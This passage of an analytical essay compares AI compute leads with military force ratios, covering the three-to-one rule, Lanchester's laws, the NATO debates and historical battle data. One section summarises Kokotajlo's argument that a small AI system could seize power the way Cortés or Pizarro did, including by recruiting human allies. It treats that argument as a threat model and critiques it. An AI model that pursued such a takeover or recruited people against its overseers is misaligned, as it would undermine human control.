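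The two countries may not be trying to win the same contest. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Like Brookings, he thinks their priority is spreading AI through the economy. If he is right, Americans who judge China by its distance from AGI are mirror-imaging, or assuming that China shares their goals. China could still suffer if the United States reached AGI first, so China's aims do not determine which contest will matter most.

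### How long armed forces take to use AI

A better model gives a country no military advantage until its armed forces can use it. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argued in 2026 that an American lead of three to six months is "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces need years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the site that most programmes get stuck between the prototype and a system that commanders trust. These programmes need clean data, secure computers, clear legal authority and connections to older equipment not designed for AI.

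Another obstacle is that most military AI systems need an internet connection, which an enemy would try to cut early in a war. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon lets the armed forces use its models only through the cloud, so they cannot build the models into weapons or sensors. In March 2026 the US Army announced a project to develop AI that works when communications fail, but it was still at an early stage.

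The Cipher Brief is right that absorption matters, but slow absorption does not cancel a lead by itself. If both countries take three years to bring a new model into service, the one that had it six months earlier will also be using it six months earlier. What counts is the difference between them:

usable lead = lead in models + rival's absorption time − own absorption time

Suppose a country has a six-month lead over a rival but needs nine months to bring a model into service, while the rival needs three. The country then has no usable lead (6 + 3 − 9 = 0). If the rival needs 12 months, the usable lead is nine months. This calculation assumes that each side waits for an equally good model. A rival willing to use a weaker one could start sooner.

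There is little evidence about how long militaries actually take to absorb AI. The Cipher Brief says that China can put its technology companies to work for its military much faster than the United States can, but it gives no measurements. *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026) describes a rapid Chinese push to bring AI into the armed forces. A related study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Such requests show what a military wants to buy, which may be very different from what its units can use. Militaries can also absorb AI quickly under pressure. Ukraine, for example, has put AI into drones while fighting a war.

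JPMorganChase found no decisive shift in the military balance from AI as of May 2026. It expects the advantages to build up gradually through better intelligence, supply and decision-making. If so, how quickly armed forces adopt each improvement could matter as much as who had the best model in a given month.

### A worked example

The figures in the following example are invented. State A's best models are six months ahead of state B's, and A has five times as much compute. Could A use its better models to gain a lasting cyber advantage over B within a year?

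The assessor first has to define success. It might mean that by the end of the year A has secret access to enough of B's power, transport and military networks to disrupt them in a crisis, while B cannot do the same to A. The advantage is lasting only if A keeps it after B has equally good models.

A suitable measure is the number of B's systems that A can secretly enter at any one time. It depends on how many new systems A breaks into each month and how quickly B finds and removes the intruders. If A breaks into 20 new systems a month and B clears a quarter of A's total each month, the total settles at 80, because B then also clears 20 a month. In general, the total settles at the number of systems A breaks into each month divided by the share that B clears each month.

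If a better model doubles A's gains to 40 a month and B's defences don't change, the total will rise towards 160. But if B also uses an equally good model to double the share it removes, from a quarter to a half, the total will settle at 80 again.

The result at the end of the year depends on how fast each state absorbs its models. If A needs nine months to absorb a new model and B needs three, both put the new model to work in month nine, and A still has access to about 80 systems at the end of the year. If A needs three months and B needs nine, A starts in month three and B starts in month 15, so A has access to about 154 systems at the end of the year. The lead in models and the compute ratio are the same in both cases. A's advantage in the second case is temporary, because its total falls back towards 80 once B's improved defences are working.

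A could do better than this if its compute advantage let it run more attacks than B's defenders could handle, or if it used its temporary access to do permanent damage. The assessor would have to examine the differences between the two states and how B might respond. JPMorganChase observes that many separate organisations of uneven skill run America's power grids, banks and hospitals, with little central control, while China's defences are more centralised. If A resembles the United States, it may be good at attacking and still have more to lose than B. A and B may also use much of the same software, so if A keeps a flaw secret in order to attack B, it leaves its own systems open to anyone else who finds the flaw.

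A's government might not have full use of its country's best model either. Anthropic was the first company to put a leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks. It later refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. A US total would include Anthropic's models both before and after that dispute.

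How B sees the situation also matters. B might disconnect its most important systems or go back to running them by hand. It might also mistake A's intrusions for preparations for war and respond with something other than a cyberattack.

The table lists what the assessor would need to know.

| What the assessor must know | Whether a published total contains it |
|---|---|
| How far A's best models are ahead of B's | Yes, roughly, as a lag or an index score |
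| How many copies of a model each state can run for cyber work | Partly; compute totals do not show how much goes to this use |
| How well the models can break into the systems B actually uses | Partly; tests of hacking ability may use different software |
| How long each state takes to put a new model into service | No |
| How quickly B finds and removes intruders | No |
| How exposed A's own networks are | No |
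| Whether A's government can use the best model, and for what | No |
| How well B could keep working during an attack and recover from it | No |
| What B believes A is doing, and how it would respond | No |

A could find out some of these things by testing its own networks and timing its own agencies. Facts about B would be harder to get. A would notice when it lost access to one of B's systems, which would help it estimate how quickly B removes intruders. But it could not be sure that B had missed the intruders who remained, since B might have found some of them and left them in place to watch them.

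## The three-to-one rule and other fixed force ratios

Soldiers have a much quicker way than net assessment to decide whether to attack. By a common rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to take a prepared position, so a commander facing 1,000 soldiers in trenches would want at least 3,000. Three to one is the best-known threshold ratio, a fixed ratio that supposedly separates success from failure.

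The rule is sensible in assuming that defenders have an advantage, since they can choose their ground, lay obstacles and fire from cover, while attackers have to come into the open to reach them. The number three is harder to justify. Davis (1995) writes in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat* that people have discussed the rule for centuries but that authoritative sources for it are hard to find. Christian (2019) reports in *An Examination of Force Ratios* that German doctrine included the rule by the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, but only for a defender with equal training, equipment and morale. A century later, US Army analysts calculated a ratio of 2.6 from a database of past battles. General William DePuy, who was responsible for the Army's 1976 operations manual, said the Army used three because it was "a good round figure".

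### What people have meant by the rule

Under one version of the rule, the attacker and the defender are equally likely to win at a force ratio of three to one. The Dupuy Institute, which studies records of past battles, attributes this version to the US Army and rejects it because attackers in its records usually won even at lower ratios.

Other versions of the rule concern losses, and they contradict one another. The Dupuy Institute found three of them in American manuals and studies. The table shows what each would mean if 3,000 soldiers (or tanks, in the 1967 version) attacked 1,000 and the defenders lost 100.

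| Version of the rule | Attacker's losses | Share of the attacking force |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides lose the same share of their forces (RAND, 1992) | 300 | 10% |
| Both sides lose the same number (US Army, 1967, for armour) | 100 | 3.3% |
| Losses are in inverse proportion to strength (US Army, 1958) | 33 | 1.1% |

In the RAND version, an attacker with a three-to-one advantage only breaks even and needs more to win comfortably, whereas in the 1958 version the same advantage already lets the attacker win with few losses.

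Planners have also used the ratio as a safety margin. The 1976 manual advised American commanders never to let an attacker outnumber them by more than three to one at the decisive point, but to have at least six to one when attacking. At four to one, therefore, a cautious commander on either side would not expect to win. The Dupuy Institute's *The Source of the U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019) traces the ratios in current American manuals to a different origin, a 1991 document that used them to help commanders decide how to position their forces before a battle. Commanders could still send reinforcements or pull back afterwards. Later manuals repeated the figures without explaining that they were meant for this initial positioning.

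People have applied fixed ratios to fights over a single hill and to whole wars. In 1941 Major Albert Wedemeyer, who was planning the American war effort, first assumed that the Allies needed twice Germany's strength across Europe. That would have taken 700 to 900 divisions, which they could not raise, so he planned to rely on aircraft and machines instead. In Vietnam, American headquarters first wanted ten soldiers for every insurgent. General William Westmoreland decided this was impossible and adopted three to one, reasoning that artillery and air power would make up the difference. Christian found no evidence that anyone had calculated how much they would help. If planners can lower the required ratio whenever they run short of troops, they can learn little from it about whether they have enough.

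### Lanchester's laws

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a mathematical account of why numbers matter in battle. He assumed that everyone in each force could shoot at anyone in the other, and that each side spread its fire evenly over the surviving enemies. Each side's losses per minute then equal the number of enemy shooters multiplied by the number of opponents each shooter can hit per minute.

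Suppose Blue has B shooters, each with effectiveness b, and Red has R shooters, each with effectiveness r. Blue loses rR shooters a minute and Red loses bB. The two sides are evenly matched if both lose the same fraction of their force each minute:

rR / B = bB / R, which gives bB² = rR²

A force's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because each extra soldier adds to his own side's fire and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A side with a third of its opponent's numbers needs nine times the quality to match it (9 × 1² = 1 × 3²).

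Small advantages in numbers also grow during a fight. Biddle (1989), in *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness*, gives the example of 120 shooters against 100 of equal quality. If they fight to the end, the larger side wipes out the smaller, losing about 54 shooters and keeping about 66 (the square root of 120² − 100²).

Davis points out that if the square law and the equal-shares version of the three-to-one rule both hold, the defender's position must make each defender nine times as effective as each attacker. Trenches and good terrain might achieve this against a frontal assault, but that is a lot to expect from them everywhere.

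The square law applies to aimed fire, such as one tank shooting at another. If artillery shells an area without knowing where the targets are, a larger force in that area suffers more hits, so having more soldiers no longer protects each one. Fighting strength is then quality multiplied by numbers, rather than by their square. Under this linear law, a side with a third of its opponent's numbers needs only three times the quality to match it. Lanchester thought the linear law also applied to hand-to-hand fighting in ancient battles, because roughly equal numbers on each side could reach an enemy at any moment. The Dupuy Institute objects that he had no data for this and misunderstood ancient warfare.

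Real battles seldom meet Lanchester's conditions. Soldiers hide, retreat and call for help, and they often shoot at the same target while ignoring others. Lanchester accepted that mathematics could not capture morale, leadership or chance. Most attempts to confirm the square law from historical battles have failed. Biddle still considers it useful for understanding small fights between forces that can see each other. In 1989, most of the Pentagon's models of land war still had something like the square law at their core.

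### The naval ratios of 1922

Battleships came closer to Lanchester's conditions than armies did, since they fought in the open and aimed at targets they could see. His example was the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. He gave the British 40 ships and their opponents 46. By his calculation, if the two whole fleets had fought each other at once, the British would have lost every ship and their opponents would have had about 23 left. But Admiral Nelson cut the enemy line in two and sent 32 ships against one half of it. By the same calculation, this would have left the British with about five ships and their opponents with none.

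The same calculation shows why Japanese planners cared about a difference of ten percentage points. In the negotiations for the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they wanted a battle fleet 70 per cent as large as the American one, and they got 60 per cent. If the ships were equally good, the square law gives fleets of those sizes 49 and 36 per cent of American fighting power. To fight the whole American fleet on equal terms, Japan would have needed ships about twice as good at 70 per cent, and nearly three times as good at 60 per cent.

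The difference is even clearer if an American fleet of 100 ships fights in two halves of 50. With 70 ships, Japan destroys the first half and has 49 left to face the second in an almost even fight. With 60 ships, it has only 33 left after the first battle and loses the second. Japan could therefore have nearly won with a ratio of 70 per cent if the Americans divided their fleet, but the same ratio would have been hopeless against the whole fleet at once.

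Even here the conversion is only approximate, because the treaty limited tonnage and Lanchester counted shooters. It also assumes that a gun battle between the fleets would decide the war.

### From one sector to a whole front

Commanders on land can also concentrate their forces, so the ratio in one sector of the front may be very different from the ratio across the whole theatre of war. Davis used the square law to work out how the two ratios are related, assuming that three to one is the break-even point in any one sector.

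Suppose a defender spreads 500 units evenly over five sectors and the attacker has about 820. The attacker leaves 67 in each of four sectors to keep the defenders there busy and sends the remaining 550 or so to the fifth, where the defender has 100. The attacker's advantage is 5.5 to one in the main sector but only about 1.6 to one overall. In the main sector it loses about 16 units for every ten the defender loses. Each loss is about 2 per cent of that side's whole army, so the two armies shrink at the same proportional rate.

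An attacker who needs a three-to-one advantage in a single sector therefore needs very roughly 1.5 to one across the theatre. Davis's estimates ran from 1.2 to 2.1, depending on how much of the front the attacker chose for its main attack, how many troops each side kept in reserve and whether the defender had guessed where the attack would come. If the defender could move troops to the main sector before the battle there was over, the attacker would need a larger advantage. In mobile warfare, where neither side has prepared positions, the figure could fall to about 0.8, so the attacker could win with the smaller army.

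### The argument over NATO

In the 1980s American scholars debated whether NATO could stop an invasion of West Germany by the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. In 1982 the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in the journal *International Security* that the Pact probably could not win quickly, though many people expected it to because it had far more weapons. The Pact had 2.8 times as much artillery as NATO and 2.5 times as many tanks, but only 1.2 times as many soldiers. Allowing for the quality of the weapons, he thought its overall advantage would not exceed two to one. The Pact would probably have to attack along six routes. He estimated that it could achieve only about 2.5 to one on each, and thought it would need between three and five to one to break through.

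Mearsheimer also made an argument that did not depend on the three-to-one rule. Hills, forests and towns limited how many divisions the Pact could fit into an attack, so most of its forces would have to wait behind the front. If NATO had enough troops to cover the line and replaced its losses as they occurred, the Pact might never be able to use its full advantage.

Samuel Huntington, another political scientist, replied in 1983 that the three-to-one rule was a cliché. He argued that Soviet commanders would choose where to attack and could use speed and deception to gather far more than three to one at a single point. Mearsheimer had assumed that NATO would know the routes in advance. Davis's calculation later showed how a modest overall advantage could produce the local one that Huntington feared. It also helps to explain why the two sides could not agree, because analysts put the Pact's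 theatre-wide advantage at 1.5 to 2.2 to one, and Davis's break-even point was somewhere between 1.5 and 2.

Analysts usually scored each army by its weapons, with extra weight for firepower. Barry Posen, a specialist in military strategy, argued in a 1984–85 article that this undervalued NATO, which spent more on command and supply, and he multiplied NATO's scores by 1.5 to correct for it. He also used a model of what happens after an attacker breaks through. An advance 20 kilometres wide and 30 deep turns 20 kilometres of front into 80, because both sides must also guard the flanks. The attacker has to leave more and more troops behind to do this, while the defender risks spreading its own too thinly. The force ratio needed to start an attack may therefore be too low to continue it.

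Joshua Epstein, of the Brookings Institution, wanted to replace fixed ratios altogether. In a static comparison, the numbers at the start determine the result. In his Adaptive Dynamic Model, set out in 1985, each day's losses and movements become the starting point for the next. Each side has a rate of loss it is willing to accept. If the defender is losing troops faster than that, it falls back, which reduces its losses but gives up ground. The attacker can then slow down, or press harder to keep the defender's losses high and accept heavier losses of its own.

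A hypothetical example shows how withdrawal can change the result even when the initial force ratio is the same. A defender that starts with 100 units, stands its ground and loses 5 per cent of its remaining units each day has about 60 left after ten days. If it instead falls back five kilometres a day and so loses only 2 per cent a day, it has about 82 left but has given up 50 kilometres. Whether that is better depends on how much ground the defender can accept losing. NATO planned to fight close to the border because it was unwilling to lose much of West Germany.

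In the spring of 1988, Epstein criticized the three-to-one rule. He objected that nobody had specified what to count, and he listed nine battles in which, by his figures, attackers had broken through with a ratio below three to one. He also gave little weight to the rule's presence in army manuals, because any commander would prefer more troops and so has a reason to say they are necessary.

That summer Eliot Cohen, a scholar of military strategy, called for better net assessment instead of better ratios. He objected that the optimists' conclusions depended on NATO noticing Soviet preparations and mobilising in time. The Pact might attack with forces already in place, before NATO could reinforce, and part of the front might then collapse. Mearsheimer had considered a surprise attack and thought it unlikely to succeed unless NATO failed to react to the warning signs. But the objection has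 lasted, and *Mearsheimer's Folly* (White, 2017) still called his claims about NATO's capability "clearly wrong". Cohen's argument exposed a weakness in every calculation that began with a troop count, because that number would depend on governments' decisions in the days before a war.

Mearsheimer replied to Epstein in the spring of 1989 that the rule applied only to breakthrough battles, in which an attacker tries to force its way through a defended line at a particular place. He argued that some of Epstein's figures were wrong and that some of the attackers had benefited from surprise or better troops. He thought that the weapon scores worked for Europe because NATO and Warsaw Pact soldiers were about equally skilled, but that analysts would have to adjust the scores for armies of unequal skill.

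Epstein replied in the same issue that Mearsheimer had not explained how to make these adjustments. Mearsheimer also had not made clear what counted as a breakthrough battle or whether to include the reserves. Without these details, a defender of the rule could explain away any battle that contradicted it.

Trevor Dupuy, the retired colonel and historian whose data both men had argued about, replied last, in the summer of 1989. He defended his research and listed what he considered Mearsheimer's errors. He thought a ratio of weapons or soldiers was misleading unless it was corrected for terrain, surprise and the quality of the troops. He had concluded from his studies that defending multiplied a force's strength by about 1.3 to more than three, depending on the ground and the time to prepare. By this estimate, an attacker may need a ratio of about three to one against strong fortifications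 but far less against soldiers who have just arrived. But Dupuy's corrections require judgement, so two analysts could calculate different ratios for the same battle.

### Facts and definitions

Some of these disputes were about facts. Epstein and Mearsheimer disagreed about how many troops had fought in particular battles, which historians could check in the archives. Cohen and Mearsheimer disagreed about how quickly NATO would react to a warning, which analysts could only estimate, with help from intelligence and exercises. The number of routes open to Soviet tanks and the skill of the soldiers on each side were also questions of fact.

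More evidence would not have settled the rest of the dispute, because Mearsheimer and Epstein could have agreed on every figure for a battle and still disagreed about whether it was a breakthrough battle. They also had different ideas of what would refute the rule. A few victories at two to one would disprove the claim that attackers always need three to one, but not the claim that they usually do. Kupchan (1989), in *Setting Conventional Force Requirements*, thought Mearsheimer had shown that Epstein's nine cases did not clearly refute the rule, but added that Mearsheimer's defence made it hard to see how anyone could test the rule. Low (2022) reports that, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Mearsheimer still applied it only to breakthrough battles.

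Epstein's model avoided some of these problems because he had to write down what he was measuring and how each quantity affected the others. But precise equations can make uncertain results look exact. For example, Epstein used his models to argue that the United States could defend its interests in the Persian Gulf with five divisions rather than up to seven. Kupchan doubted that any existing model was accurate enough to support such conclusions, because analysts understood too little about ground combat and had unreliable data.

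The choice of threshold had large practical consequences. By one estimate that Kupchan cites, after 100 days of mobilisation the Pact would have forces equivalent to 81 American armoured divisions and NATO would have 46. If NATO could hold when outnumbered two to one, it needed about 41 and had five to spare. If it could hold only when outnumbered 1.5 to one, it needed 54 and was eight short. That difference of 13 divisions was much larger than the one or two that politicians in Washington were arguing about adding or removing.

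### What a threshold ratio has to specify

Anyone who proposes a threshold ratio has to say what is being counted. The Warsaw Pact's advantage in 1982 was 1.2, 2.5 or 2.8 to one, depending on whether one counted soldiers, tanks or artillery. Compute ratios have the same problem, because chips differ too. How much a ratio matters also depends on the type of contest. Lanchester squared the size of each force because the two forces were destroying each other's shooters. Data centres training models do not destroy each other, so a ten-to-one lead in compute is no reason to expect a hundredfold advantage.

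The threshold also has to specify the level at which the two sides are compared, because three to one in a sector may correspond to 1.5 to one across a theatre. The local ratio can be larger or smaller than the overall one. An attacker who concentrates forces has a larger advantage at the decisive point than overall, whereas the American lead in chips is smaller between individual projects than between countries.

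A force ratio also needs a definition of success. Success could mean an even chance of winning, equal losses or a breakthrough, and each implies a different threshold. For AI, it could mean matching a rival's best model, running as many copies as the rival does, or stopping the rival from using its model.

A threshold holds only if other things are equal, and its users have to say which things. The German version of 1870 required equal training, equipment and morale. Davis would apply the three-to-one rule only to equally competent armies, when one attacks frontally and the other holds prepared positions on good defensive ground. He noted that the American-led coalition attacking Iraqi forces in 1991 needed a much lower ratio, because its troops were better and its air power kept the Iraqis from moving forces to meet the attack.

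## What the records of battles and wars show

Historians have counted the soldiers in hundreds of past battles, so researchers can check how often attackers won at each force ratio. If three to one were a real threshold, attackers would usually lose below it and win above it.

### Battles

The Dupuy Institute tested the rule on two databases. The larger one covers 752 engagements between 1904 and 1991, fought mostly by divisions (army units of very roughly 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers). The Institute had both a force ratio and a result for 672 of them. It excluded 102 of those because the attacker made only a limited attack, such as sending one battalion to probe the defences, which left 570. The other covers 243 battles between 1600 and 1900. Almost all were field battles, and most lasted a single day.

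The table combines the Institute's figures into wider bands.

| Attackers per defender | Attacker won, 1904–1991 | Engagements | Attacker won, 1600–1900 | Battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 47% | 72 | 54% | 94 |
| 1 to 1.99 | 64% | 241 | 59% | 109 |
| 2 to 2.99 | 81% | 97 | 52% | 23 |
| 3 to 3.99 | 72% | 69 | 71% | 7 |
| 4 to 5.99 | 73% | 55 | 75% | 4 |
| 6 or more | 94% | 36 | 67% | 6 |

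In the modern engagements, attackers with more soldiers generally did better, but there was no threshold at three to one. A threshold would have made the success rate jump at that ratio, but the rate was lower just above three to one than just below it. The dip may well be chance, since each band contains fewer than 100 engagements.

In the older battles, the ratio of attacking to defending soldiers hardly mattered. Attackers with fewer soldiers than the defender won slightly more often than attackers with two to three times as many. Only 17 attackers had at least three times as many soldiers as the defender, and 12 of them won.

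US Army analysts got a similar result in the 1980s from 598 battles that Trevor Dupuy's research organisation had compiled. According to the Dupuy Institute, attackers who outnumbered the defender by at least three to one won 74 per cent of the time. Attackers with lower ratios won between 58 and 63 per cent of the time, even when the defender had up to one and a half times their numbers. A three-to-one advantage therefore helped, but attackers had it in fewer than a fifth of the battles and usually won without it.

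These averages mix good armies with bad ones. In the fighting around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, German attackers with at least about twice as many soldiers as the Soviet defenders succeeded in all 21 cases. Soviet attackers with two to three times as many soldiers as the Germans failed in four of nine cases.

When the two armies were about equally good, the ratio was a better guide to who won. In France and Germany in 1944, all five attacks at one to one or below failed, 79 per cent of the 48 attacks at between 1.15 and 1.88 to one succeeded, and all 42 attacks at 2.71 to one or more succeeded. The armies of the American Civil War were also closely matched in training and weapons. Attackers with fewer soldiers than the defender won two of 14 battles, those with up to twice as many won eight of 26, and those with more than twice as many won six of nine.

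An attacker with 1.5 soldiers per defender would therefore have been likely to win in 1944 and likely to lose in the Civil War. The samples are small, and a count of soldiers leaves out the aircraft and artillery that helped the Allies in 1944. Still, the break-even ratio appears to change from one war to another, even when the opposing armies are similar.

Force ratios were even worse at predicting losses. The Dupuy Institute plotted them against casualties for the 243 older battles and for 628 modern engagements. Under RAND's version of the three-to-one rule, both sides should lose the same share of their forces when the ratio is three to one. Only one battle in each set came close to that combination. The Institute also found no support for the other two versions and described the modern data as mostly noise. It thinks numbers affect casualties only indirectly, by helping to decide who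 wins.

More than four-fifths of the 570 modern engagements come from the Second World War, so they are much better evidence about that war than about modern war in general.

### Battles that commanders chose to fight

The records contain only the attacks that commanders decided to make. Dupuy pointed out that an attacker picks the time and place, and that a defender who sees no hope usually withdraws if possible. Commanders who attack without a large advantage in numbers often have some other reason for confidence, such as better troops or a chance of surprise.

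Dupuy estimated that surprise multiplies a force's strength by 1.5 to 2.5. An attacker with 1.5 soldiers per defender who doubles that strength through surprise has the equivalent of a three-to-one advantage. If that attacker won, a database of troop numbers alone would show a victory at 1.5 to one.

The effect could be large. Suppose commanders have 100 opportunities to attack at equal numbers and would win 30 if they took them all. They recognise most of the winnable ones, so they attack 40 times and win 26. The record would show a 65 per cent success rate at equal numbers, although attacks chosen at random would succeed only 30 per cent of the time.

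The record is therefore a reasonable guide to whether an attack that has begun will succeed, but a poor one for a commander ordered to attack wherever the army is. That commander might need three to one, and the databases don't rule that out. The record still contradicts the Army's version of the rule, which is a claim about what happened in past battles.

This kind of selection also depends on attackers judging their chances well. Governments that started wars once seemed to manage this. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won more than 70 per cent of the time before 1900, but only about a third of the time since 1945, so a government's decision to fight is now weak evidence that it has a hidden advantage.

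### Insurgencies

Planners fighting insurgents have used two fixed ratios. The older one, which American headquarters first wanted in Vietnam, is ten soldiers per insurgent. The newer one is 20 soldiers or police per 1,000 inhabitants, regardless of the number of insurgents, on the theory that the main job is to protect the population. A country of 30 million people would need 600,000 soldiers or police. The Dupuy Institute notes that the US Army and the joint staff removed such figures from their counterinsurgency manuals in 2013 and 2014, but the Army's 2014 manual for staff officers still gave 20 per 1,000 as the usual minimum.

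The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) describes a test of the first ratio by the British defence ministry. Andrew Hossack and his team collected data on 44 conflicts since the First World War and used 34 of them. They found a weak relationship between the ratio and success. Governments with ten soldiers per insurgent had a 47 per cent chance of winning, and those with 100 had a 77 per cent chance. Each tenfold increase added 30 percentage points, so doubling the force added only about nine.

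Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist, tested the second ratio in *Security Studies* in 2011, using data on 171 campaigns since the First World War. Governments with more troops per inhabitant tended to do better, but he found little support for 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants as a dividing line. Woodford (2016) reviewed several such studies in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* and reports that they generally found that more troops went with better results.

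The true effect of numbers could be larger than these studies suggest. Governments send more soldiers to fight the insurgencies that are going badly for them, so a simple comparison would make the extra soldiers look less useful than they were. An article published by the U.S. Army tries to deal with this by replacing the single ratio for every country with a formula in which the required force depends on how intense the insurgency is, as well as on the population and the share of local troops.

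### Whole wars

In *Military Power*, his 2004 book on conventional war, Stephen Biddle wrote that the standard measures of national capability, such as the size of a country's economy or armed forces, had been no better than a coin toss at predicting military results.

Biddle's explanation was force employment, the way an army uses its soldiers and weapons. By 1914, firepower had become so deadly that large groups of soldiers could not survive in the open. Armies learned to spread out, use cover, suppress the enemy with fire and combine infantry with tanks and artillery. An army that cannot do all this may lose its soldiers before their numbers can count, as Iraq did in 1991 despite its modern equipment. Superior numbers can therefore be decisive or almost irrelevant, depending on how both sides fight.

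An army's skill in using its forces explains many past results, but a forecaster would have to judge that skill before the war. The Dupuy Institute notes that Biddle himself thought predictions based on force employment had a poor record.

The coin-toss result also has a selection problem. A government that knows it is weaker will usually give way without fighting. When it does fight, it often has a compensating advantage, such as caring more about the outcome. Resources could therefore matter a great deal in disputes between countries and still be a poor predictor of who wins the few that become wars.

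Some single numbers have predicted the winners of battles better than others. Michael Beckley, a political scientist, compared possible explanations for the results of 381 battles since 1900. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2010), the best single predictor of the winner was income per person. Richer countries tend to have more reliable equipment and more skilled soldiers, so income partly reflects the quality that a count of soldiers leaves out. The count still matters, because even if one Finnish soldier is worth ten Russians, as a Finnish saying has it, Finland could lose to an army more than ten times the size of its own.

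Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018) combined size and quality in one measure. He argued that measures such as population and gross domestic product (GDP) are misleading because they count a country's assets without subtracting its liabilities. A country with a huge, poor population has a large economy, but it uses most of what it produces to feed, police and protect its own people. Only what remains is available to compete with other countries. As a simple estimate of these net resources, Beckley multiplied GDP by GDP per person.

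Suppose country A has 400 million people who each produce $500 a year, and country B has 25 million who each produce $3,000. A's economy is $200 billion and B's is $75 billion, so A leads by nearly three to one. Multiplying each country's GDP in billions by its income per person gives A 100,000 and B 225,000, which puts B ahead by more than two to one. China and Britain were in roughly this position during the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, which China lost despite having the larger economy.

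Beckley's measure identified the winners of past wars and disputes better than GDP or a widely used index of military capability did. This supports the use of totals, because a total that fails may simply include the wrong things, and an analyst can sometimes correct that without studying the whole contest. A national total of AI chips is also a gross figure if some of the chips are idle.

Someone who already knows who won can keep trying formulas until one fits. This is less of a worry with Beckley's formula, which is simple, than with an index that has a dozen adjustable weights. But the formula can still be badly wrong about a particular war. In 2021 Russia's economy was about nine times as large as Ukraine's, and its income per person was more than twice as high. By Beckley's formula, Russia led by more than 20 to one, yet it failed to take Kyiv in 2022. The Bulwark's *Why War Still Surprises*,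 a review of a book by the historian Phillips O'Brien, describes his complaint that many people had regarded Russia as a great power despite its weak economy and corrupt politics. Beckley's measure corrects for a weak economy but not directly for corruption or for a plan of attack that assumed little resistance, and it leaves out the weapons that other countries sent to Ukraine.

In *Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, Tellis, Bially and colleagues (2000) proposed replacing a single measure of national power with an examination of three things in turn: a country's resources, how well its government and society turn them into usable power, and what its armed forces can do as a result. The last includes training, doctrine and relations between soldiers and politicians as well as budgets and weapons. They wrote the study at RAND for the US Army, partly because some aggregate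 indicators had ranked both the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers before the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq's forces proved ineffective in war.

Tellis and colleagues warned that their framework would not allow any "automatic computation" of a country's power. They meant it for experts to study a few important countries closely, one at a time. It therefore covers much more than Beckley's formula, but nobody can run it on a hundred past wars to see how often it would have been right.

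### Small forces that conquered large ones

In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo used three extreme cases to argue that an AI system might be able to seize power without first controlling a large share of the world's resources. Kokotajlo later co-wrote *Takeoff Forecast*.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and within about two years brought down the Aztec Empire, which ruled millions of people. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, whose army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. Between 1510 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque took the ports of Goa, Malacca and Hormuz with at most a few thousand men at a time, which gave Portugal a powerful position in Indian Ocean trade. Kokotajlo stressed that all three men lived before the industrial revolution and that their technology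 was better than their opponents' but not overwhelmingly so.

Disease partly explains the Spanish victories. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor and many of the defenders before the final siege. An epidemic had probably also killed an Inca emperor, whose sons then fought a civil war that was just ending when Pizarro arrived. After readers raised this objection, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. Afonso's case is his best answer to the objection, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with much the same diseases as Europeans.

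The Spaniards also had far more help than the usual figures show. By the final siege, Cortés had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Kokotajlo could reply that recruiting those allies was part of Cortés's skill, and that an AI system might recruit people too. But a force ratio for the siege would still have to include the Tlaxcalans, which would make it look much less remarkable.

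People remember these expeditions because they succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men inland through Florida, and only four survived. Afonso himself failed to take Aden in 1513. Three famous victories show that a tiny force can sometimes win, but estimating how often would require a list of all similar expeditions, including the failures.

In each conquest, the ratio of populations did not measure what decided the outcome. Pizarro invited Atahualpa to a town square and ambushed him there among several thousand mostly unarmed attendants, so he did not have to defeat the Inca army in the field that day. Power was so concentrated in the emperor that his army did not attack while the Spaniards held him. Afonso wanted ports and sea routes rather than whole countries, so his ships' guns mattered more than the size of the inland population. A net assessment might have revealed both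 weaknesses, although the Incas knew far too little about the Spaniards to make one.

### What a ratio was worth to a forecaster

A forecaster who predicted that the attacker would win every one of the Dupuy Institute's 570 modern engagements would have been right about 390 times, or 68 per cent of the time. One who predicted a win only when the attacker had at least as many soldiers as the defender would have been right just four more times. One who predicted a win only when the attacker had at least three times as many soldiers would have been right 47 per cent of the time.

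Ratios look more useful if the forecaster can give odds instead of a yes or no. Attackers succeeded about half the time when they had fewer soldiers than the defender, roughly two times in three when they had up to twice as many, and three times in four when they had two to six times as many. Above six to one, they won 34 of 36 engagements. A forecaster should therefore adjust the odds a little for a modest difference in numbers and a lot for a very large one, at least for battles of this kind.

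No fixed threshold held across these tests. An attacker had an even chance at a ratio of a little over one to one in 1944 and about two to one in the American Civil War. Hossack's figures imply that a government fighting insurgents would need about 13 to one.

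## How much capability a compute lead buys

Too few AI contests have finished for anyone to test whether compute ratios predict the winner, as historians have done with force ratios. Analysts can still ask the narrower question of how many months ahead a developer's models should be if it has ten times a rival's compute. They have to count the chips on each side and then work out how much progress the extra chips add.

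### Counting the chips

In a December 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Pilz and Khan estimated the American advantage over China at the end of 2026. The ratio depends on what one counts.

| What the ratio compares | United States to China |
|---|---|
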